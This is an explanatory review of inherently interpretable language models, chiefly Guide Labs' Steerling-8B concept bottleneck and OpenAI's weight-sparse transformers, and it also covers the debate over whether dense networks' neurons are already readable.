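A concept bottleneck for birds or knee X-rays needs between ten and about a hundred concepts. A language model needs thousands, because it may have to continue a recipe, a proof or a court ruling. It also needs a huge training text labeled with where each concept occurs. The company Guide Labs built both the concept set and the labeled text, and used them to train Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Guide Labs also runs a product, Clarity, on the model, so it has a commercial interest in how interpretable the model looks. Most of the evidence comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company first released in June 2026.

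Designs before Steerling were much smaller. Backpack language models (2023) built predictions from several unnamed "sense" vectors for each word. Ismail and colleagues (2024) extended concept bottlenecks to generative models and added an unlabeled channel, because no list of concepts covers everything. Sun and colleagues (2025) built bottlenecks for language models that classify text, with concepts such as "sport" and "business" for news articles. Steerling also has an unlabeled channel, alongside over 33,000 named concepts.

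Steerling fills in blanks rather than writing one token at a time from left to right, as most language models do. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a blank marker, and the model predicts the original tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills them in any order, and moves on to the next block. The researchers chose this design, called a diffusion language model, partly because it teaches the model to recognize a missing word, which deals with the missing-word problem in feature attribution.

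### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so the researchers built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens each (256 for mathematics and code). A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering things like topic, purpose and tone. This gives 14 million different tags.
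2. Group tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and drop about 17,000 that the same language model rates as incoherent. Have the language model name and describe each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remain, and 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone, bring the total to 33,732.
3. Train a smaller network on 2.3 million labelled chunks and use it to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

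The labels are noisy. Mistral Small also judged them, on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent, 2 weakly present and 3 moderately present. Labels from the final network averaged 2.94 on new chunks. The researchers count a 2 as a success, which suits a system built to miss as little as possible, but it means Steerling often learned from labels that barely fit the text. Using the same language model to write the tags and judge the results could also leave its mistakes undetected, although people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

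### How a score splits into concepts

In an ordinary language model, the transformer (the stack of layers that does most of the computing) outputs a list of activations, h. For each token y in the vocabulary, the output layer multiplies h by a list of weights $W_y$ to get that token's score. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

Steerling adds a concept module between the transformer and the output layer. Small networks in the module read h and estimate a strength between 0 and 1 for each concept, $k_i$ for the named ones and $u_j$ for another 101,196 without names. Each concept also has a learned direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, and whatever remains of h is the residual, ε. The score of token y is then

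$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y \;+\; \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y \;+\; \varepsilon^\top W_y .$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept or of the residual, and the terms add up exactly. After the later stages of training, the module uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so the list of terms is short enough to read.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, (2.0, 1.2), and the model is choosing between "flour", with output weights (2, 0), and "soil", with output weights (0.5, 1.5). The concept "baking" has strength 0.8 and direction (2, 0.5), so it contributes 0.8 × (2, 0.5) = (1.6, 0.4) to h.

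| Part of h | Vector | Points for "flour" | Points for "soil" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | (1.6, 0.4) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Gardening | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Residual | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.2) | 4.0 | 2.8 |

According to the table, removing "baking" should lower the score for "flour" to 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 and the score for "soil" to 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4, so "soil" should score higher. Subtracting the baking vector, (1.6, 0.4), from h leaves (0.4, 0.8). The output layer then gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for "flour" and 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 for "soil", as predicted. The residual has to keep its old value during this edit. If the module recalculated it as whatever remains of h, the residual would include the baking vector and neither score would change.

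The sum would be exact for any vectors, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction. If we renamed "baking" to "sailing", or replaced its direction with a random one, the total would still be 4.0 because the residual would make up any difference. We could split the final activation of any ordinary language model with a linear output layer in the same way. Training therefore has to make the "baking" vector relate to baking and make the concepts contribute a good share of the prediction.

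The split also covers only the last multiplication. Before that, thirty-two transformer layers computed h, and another small network turned h into a strength of 0.8 for "baking". A reader learns that "baking" favoured "flour", but not why "baking" received that strength.

### Training the concepts in

The transformer and the concept module train together from the start, on a sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss rewards correct guesses for the blanked-out tokens.
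- The concept loss rewards agreement with the Atlas labels.
- The reconstruction loss pushes the unnamed concepts to account for whatever the correctly labelled named concepts leave over.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts of h.

The last two update only the unnamed concepts. Training also switches off the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

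Atlas labels whole chunks, not words, so the concept loss first combines the strengths at the chunk's blanked-out tokens into one probability that the concept appears somewhere among them:

$$k^{chunk} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

A single token with strength 0.63 gives a chunk probability of 0.63, and so do 100 tokens with strength 0.01 each, so the model can't learn from the labels which words express a concept. It has to learn that from the other losses. Atlas also marks only the concepts it finds. As written, the loss treats every other concept as absent, so it penalises Steerling for detecting one that Atlas missed.

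Joint training also rewards leakage. To partly counter this, the researchers often replaced the predicted strengths with the Atlas labels during training, which seems to matter a lot. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-weight model, they scored from 1 to 5 how well the words each concept makes more likely match its name. The score reached about 3.7 when they kept substituting labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the substitution out. They phased it out later in Steerling's training because no labels are available in normal use, and by then the score held steady.

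### Five conditions for an explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls a model "inherently interpretable" for a given kind of explanation if its training procedure ensures that five conditions hold. The design helps with all five, but some part of each still has to be tested.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. Steerling's concepts sit between the transformer and the output layer, but tests have to show whether its predictions depend on them or on the residual.
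- Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention will do before anyone tries it. Arithmetic guarantees this for edits just before the output layer, as with flour and soil. It guarantees nothing for edits further back.
- Validity: training has included the altered states that the intervention produces. Blanking out words meets this condition, because Steerling trained on blanks. Pretraining included no edits to concepts.
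- Interpretation: each concept's description is accurate. The Atlas labels give training something to aim at. Whether the trained variable matches its description, and contains nothing else, remains to be tested.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest. Training pushes the residual down, but the share has to be measured.

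The five conditions apply to particular questions about an output, such as which concepts contributed to it. The researchers don't claim that a model meeting all five is transparent throughout.

Steerling also explains outputs by input words and by training data, but both explanations have gaps. To score an input word, the researchers move its embedding gradually from the blank marker to the word and add up the gradients along the way. Training covers only the two ends of this path, since each token is either blank or not, although the researchers say it covers the whole path. To explain an output by training data, Steerling retrieves training passages similar to it. The February release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), described this as showing which data "drove the output", whereas the later paper claims only similarity. That similarity is measured indirectly, because the passages'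 index comes from a second network and a third translates Steerling's activations into the second network's terms.

### How much passes through the named concepts?

The table gives the four metrics the company tracks after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, after "mid-training" on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code, and after tuning on dialogues to make the model follow instructions.

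| Metric | What it measures | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting named concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between named and unnamed parts | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the score from all concepts, named or not | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
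| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Fit between a concept's name and the words it favours | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept contribution of 0.876 is easy to misread as the share of predictions that passes through named concepts. It counts the unnamed ones too, and the paper gives no separate figure for the named ones. For token y, the metric is

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|},$$

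where each term is that part's total contribution to the score. For "flour" in the example it is 3.8 out of 4.0, or 95%, but the named concepts alone account for 80%. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts add 10 points, the unnamed ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 4, the metric is 20/24, or 83%, even though the final score of 4 equals the residual's contribution.

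The unnamed concepts are trained to reconstruct h, and their loss doesn't reward them for being interpretable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that thousands of them are understandable, and invites readers to match some to the words they make more likely. But people can only interpret these concepts after training, so their names are post-hoc explanations and are open to the same questions as explanations of sparse autoencoder features. The concepts also overlap heavily. To save memory, the researchers built all 101,196 directions from 256 basic ones, so many different combinations of concepts add up to the same vector.

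The independence loss matters for the same reason. If the named and unnamed parts both carry information about baking, the split of credit between them is partly arbitrary. Instruction tuning nearly doubled this loss, so the two parts are least separate in the version people would chat with.

A more basic problem is that the residual makes the concepts unnecessary in normal use. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier account of the design, described cutting the direct path from h to the output so that every prediction had to go through concepts. The released model keeps the residual, which is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. Deleting the concept module and sending h straight to the output layer would therefore produce the same text. The concepts affect the output only when somebody edits them or drops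 the residual.

When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-weight model without the residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. They judged this drop too large. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the contribution metric because it is an intervention. But it leaves the unnamed concepts in place, and a test of the named concepts would have to remove the unnamed ones too.

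### Do the names describe the variables?

To check the concept names, the researchers took 100 concepts and listed the words that occur unusually often in chunks labelled with each one. Nine annotators saw only these words, made up a name for them and rated how clearly they formed a single concept. The annotators found a recognisable concept 55% of the time, a borderline one 27% and noise 17%.

For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several names without knowing where each came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names given by other people averaged 3.50. Names taken from related concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, so the annotators weren't just approving anything plausible. This is good evidence that a language model can name groups of words about as well as people can.

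However, the study tested Atlas, not Steerling. The words came from the labelled text, so the result would have been the same if nobody had trained the model. The study therefore doesn't test the interpretation condition, which is about what the model's own variables contain.

Known concept alignment measures how well a concept's name fits the words whose scores its direction raises most, as rated by Mistral Small. Steerling scores 3.77, between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept. But the metric tests only the direction, so a concept can score well even if its strength responds to the wrong texts.

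The concept loss measures when concepts become active, but a value of 0.002 is hard to interpret. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In a test of the labelling network, chunks had about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

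The release post gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, which shows that Steerling has learned a lot about when they apply. But the module uses only the 32 top-ranked concepts, and if that AUC holds within a single chunk, about 1,300 absent concepts would on average rank above a present one. A few very bad rankings could account for much of that average, so the AUC alone doesn't show how often the right concepts are in the top 32.

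None of the four metrics tests for leakage. The paper gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The variable's description would be incomplete even though its contribution to a score would be exactly right. The leakage scores that Parisini and colleagues developed for smaller bottlenecks could check for this, at least for concepts with reliable labels.

### Steering

If the model uses the concepts to make its predictions, changing them should change what it writes. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes adding, removing and combining concepts while the model runs. To steer towards a concept, the researchers add its direction to the activations at several transformer layers. This changes what the later layers compute, so the researchers can no longer predict the result from the exact split and have to find it by experiment.

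Their experiment follows Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), who compared ways of steering language models and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Steerling produced text for 72 concepts, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

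| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered toward them. They concluded that Steerling had no way to respond to such steering because its training had never included it. So the pretrained model did not meet the validity condition for concept edits.

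During mid-training, the researchers therefore steered Steerling toward chosen concepts and rewarded it for activating them and for writing words associated with them. In a trial run, adding this training raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with almost no effect on ordinary benchmarks. The final model scored 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved with the pretrained model. The training makes steering more useful but weaker as evidence about explanations, because a model can learn to respond to steering toward a concept without relying on that concept when it isn't being steered.

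Removing a concept can have side effects. When the researchers subtracted a publishing concept from the scores, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The researchers fixed this by subtracting the concept only where it had raised a score. This produces better text but, unlike the removal in the flour example, leaves part of the concept's effect in place.

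### What does it cost?

To measure how the concept module affects performance, the researchers trained small left-to-right and diffusion transformers with and without it, ranging from 10 million to 5 billion weights. They conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as computing power increases.

The results fit this conclusion, but the paper describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, while the compute targets it lists differ by a factor of only about 50, or 31 for models with concepts. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Its loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. Models with concepts also improved slightly faster as compute grew, probably because the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's weights and hurts its performance.

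The module makes up about 4% of Steerling's weights, and the researchers expect it to make up under 1% in the largest models. That estimate assumes the list of concepts stays the same length, but they hope to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its direction. A million concepts would therefore take about 8.2 billion weights, as many as the whole model has now, unless the researchers find a way to compress the lists.

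All four metrics improved with compute in the small models, which is the paper's most surprising claim. For Steerling, three of them landed close to the predictions. The paper highlights that the fourth, the independence loss, was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone. But a second formula, which accounts for model size and amount of data separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62. By that standard, Steerling's named and unnamed concepts overlap far more than expected.

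On seven benchmarks, the mid-trained Steerling averaged 51.6, about 11% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two of the older ones, and lost to the rest. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, at 26%. Steerling averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, while five other models averaged 45.4.

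These gaps can't be attributed to the concept module alone, because the models also differ in training data, compute and design. The researchers attribute some of Steerling's early weakness to too little mathematics and code in the training data and to blanking out too many words. Comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model, trained on the same data without the module, would isolate the module's effect on performance, but at that size the paper compares Steerling only with other organisations' models.

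### Tests from outside the company

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, set Steerling's concept strengths to chosen values and also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, with post-hoc tools. It concluded that such methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the models' internal representations are nearly perfect. This is evidence against being able to diagnose a mistake through the concepts and then fix it by editing them.

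The study is weak evidence about Steerling's explanations, though. It describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are. It also appeared in March 2026, a month after the company released a base model without instruction tuning, so Steerling may have been at a disadvantage against an instruction-tuned Qwen model.

A sceptical forum post, *Steerling-8B*, compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output layer. It warns that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts have no causal effect on its predictions. The concepts do have an effect at the last step, where removing one changes the scores by a known amount. But the worry is fair for the earlier computation, because the transformer may compute its prediction in some other way and the concepts may only describe the result.

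As of late 2026, no one appears to have published independent measurements of the four metrics or of the share that passes through named concepts alone. Outsiders could make them, because the weights are public and Guide Labs provides a notebook that splits each token's score into named, unnamed and residual parts.

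## Can training make a model's internal connections readable?

Steerling's concepts explain only the last step of a prediction. The thirty-two layers before it are as hard to read as those in any other transformer. Researchers can also change how they train a network's inner layers, without adding an explainer or concept labels. They restrict the form the network can take, then analyse the finished network with post-hoc methods, hoping the restriction has made it easier to interpret.

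The most thorough attempt limits the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

### Setting most weights to zero

In a transformer, each token has a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is called a channel. MLP layers contain the neurons, which work on one token at a time, and attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron connects to every channel, so each neuron has thousands of connections.

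Many researchers think dense models are hard to read because of superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this after training, while Gao and colleagues tried to discourage it during training.

After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps. It also allows only about one activation in four to be nonzero. A neuron that uses a concept spread over ten channels needs ten of its few dozen connections to read it, so training tends to put the concept in one place.

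To check whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the circuit small. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

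Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. When the researchers froze only a sparse model's circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, which shows that the circuit was necessary.

The factor of 16 partly reflects how the researchers measured size. Their main measure counts edges, the nonzero weights between nodes in the circuit. Ten neurons reading from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps a dozen in a sparse one, even if both circuits use the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference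 was smaller. So the sparse models do have an advantage, but its size depends on the task and the measure.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening mark. One neuron becomes active for either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
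2. Ten layers later, an attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and ignores the tokens in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that somebody could find such a circuit by following connections, without knowing the task beforehand. The other 32 connections show that the components also do other things. When the researchers looked at code in general, only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning.

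### A circuit that counts brackets, and how it fails

Another task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers learned from the circuit for this task how to make the model fail.

The circuit marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

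An average is a poor way to count brackets. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one bracket. If the simple list follows a two-token comment containing a stray opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or 0.17, and the model closes two.

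Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the whole model. The errors on long lists tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. These failures are much stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss, because the researchers had not used them to find the circuit. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists.

The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and their account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Interpreting each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

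### Pruning can invent a circuit

Drori found that searching for small circuits can produce an explanation of something the model doesn't do. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had never learned this rule, but by choosing which nodes to freeze, the search assembled a circuit from about 30 of the model's nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes.

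Even on sensible tasks, some nodes changed their meaning once the rest of the network was frozen. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On these sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by checking the first person's gender, or by checking the second person's and choosing the opposite. The whole model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, so it must mostly have checked the first person. Many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found a circuit that was almost always wrong on these same-gender sentences.

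Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would give more faithful circuits, but that they would need about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism also concerns the search for circuits and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. But Gao and colleagues measured success mainly with that search, so their comparison with dense models needs repeating with a search that passes these tests. The evidence for the quotation and bracket circuits is stronger because the researchers tested individual nodes by hand and successfully used the bracket circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs.

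### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. Some of this inefficiency looks fixable, such as the part caused by neurons that stop responding to anything during training. The rest comes from the irregular pattern of zero weights, and the researchers expect that such networks will probably never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. Guide Labs, by contrast, estimates only a small fixed penalty for Steerling's concept module.

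Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions, while widening it with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think these models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones. They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger models might share.

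### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, reports that 17 to 35% of individual nonzero weights in two sparse models have a describable role across all the text the model sees, compared with 5 to 9% in two dense models.

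Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give the full method. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short program that picks out such places. To score the program f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f says it matters:

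$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_f}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Here L is the model's loss with the weight removed everywhere, restored only where the program f applies, or left intact. Recovery is 1 if restoring the weight where f applies undoes all the damage from removing it. Restoring it everywhere else should undo almost none of the damage. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75 where f applies and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and f picks out no more than half of the text.

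One weight in OpenAI's model passed with the rule "the token is `import` or `from`". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, and their rules include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed a test on new text and the percentage that passed a stricter test on ten further samples.

| Model | Trained on | New text | Stricter test |
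|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | Mixed text | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training text. The sparse model does better by a factor of two on new text and by a factor of six on the stricter test. OpenAI's model may do best partly because code is full of fixed keywords, which suit rules about single tokens.

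Most weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may depend on properties that rules about nearby tokens can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models being explained stayed in the same order. A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

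### Bridges to an existing model

Studying a sparse model explains how that model works, but most people want an explanation of the dense model they already use. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models to work in parallel with a fixed dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

Training combines three goals. The sparse model should predict text well, each bridge should translate accurately in both directions, and hybrid runs should match the dense model's output. A hybrid run passes text through the first layers of one model, across a bridge, and through the remaining layers of the other. Training changes only the sparse model and the bridges, so the result is a post-hoc explanation in which the explainer is an entire second network.

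The researchers tested bridges by editing the sparse model and translating the edit to the dense model. In a bridged model, they found a channel that holds the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, they edited a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those that begin with "while". The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

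These edits show that the bridge can find a direction that affects the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model normally uses that direction. As in the two-unit example of a misleading intervention, an edit can work by activating a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Matching outputs would be even weaker evidence. Suppose a dense model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first working out "Texas" and then "Austin". A second model could give the same answer by going from "Dallas" to "Austin" in one step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model whose workings are known. The explainers it studies, which imitate a network's MLP layers with sparse features, can replace a chain of steps with several one-step shortcuts. Hybrid runs make such shortcuts harder for a bridged model but don't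 rule them out, because the dense activations in the middle layers may still contain "Dallas".

Evidence for a shared computation would have to come from the intermediate steps. If both models work out the state first, changing "Texas" to "California" at that step should make both answer "Sacramento". Removing the translated direction from the dense model should break the behaviour, and the sparse circuit should predict which unusual inputs make the dense model fail. Gao and colleagues think they will need some version of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in any of their circuits. This method swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the output stays the same. So far they have published two edits, each to a single hand-picked channel. The bracket failure on long lists also occurs in dense models, which is encouraging, but a model could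 fail on long lists for other reasons.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

Several results from 2026 cast doubt on the assumption behind these efforts, that dense models are unreadable in their own units. The results suggest that researchers had been looking at the wrong units or using poor tools.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, chooses between "is" and "are" after "the parent" or "the parents". They ranked the model's neurons by their effect on this choice, kept the top few and froze the rest at their averages. If m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, then

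$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all frozen})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{all frozen})}.$$

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 brought faithfulness close to 1. SAE features did no better.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because of where they measured MLP layers. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the results into the channels. Researchers had usually measured after the mixing, and measuring before it made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that applying the function to each neuron separately makes training more likely to line concepts up with individual neurons, whereas nothing after the mixing has this effect. The remaining gap closed when they switched to relevance patching, the gradient method that did best in Pando.

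The 100 neurons are not directly comparable with the 12 nodes of the quotation circuit. The tasks differ, and relevance patching treats the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain how the model finds the subject of the sentence, while the quotation circuit includes the step that finds the opening mark. Drori's nonsense circuit also shows that a small set of neurons is not an explanation by itself.

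*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a paper from October 2026, finds that many of the features learned by transcoders, which are trained explainers, correspond closely to single neurons. For these features, the matching neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active with a median AUC of at least 0.977.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the idea of superposition, put forward the boldest version of this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the field had misread its main evidence and that a network's own neurons are the right things to study.

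The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Those extra cases help test the V-shape explanation, because anyone can think of something that cats and cars have in common, but a wrong guess would probably fail on new images.

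Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of its inputs looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too precisely, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

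In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI rated only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, as interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 sampled neurons from the same model. Better tools must explain some of the change, and a looser standard may also contribute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

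Part of Cammarata's evidence also supports changing how models are trained. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, so readability came as a side effect, without the drawbacks of sparse weights.

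### Readable neurons, unreadable connections

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less.

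Some neurons remain hard to describe. *DUNE* (2026) found one in Gemma 3 270M that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. That model is tiny, and Cammarata expects small models to have broader neurons, so this example is weak evidence about large ones.

Another problem is that a full account of any one prediction gets longer as models grow, even though each neuron may become easier to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Nanda also objects, in Hindustan Times, that knowing part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee anything about what the neurons do together.

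Readable neurons don't imply readable connections. In the stricter test of single weights, researchers could describe the role of at most 1.5% of a dense model's weights. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have one clear role even if it depends on thousands of small weights that are hard to interpret individually. Linsefors (2026) offers a possible reason in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition in the channels that carry information between layers, where the need to compress is greatest, and not in the neurons. If so, researchers could name most neurons in a dense model and still struggle to trace how one affects another, which sparse training makes easier.

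## What happens when a model is trained on its own explanations or on readings of its internals?

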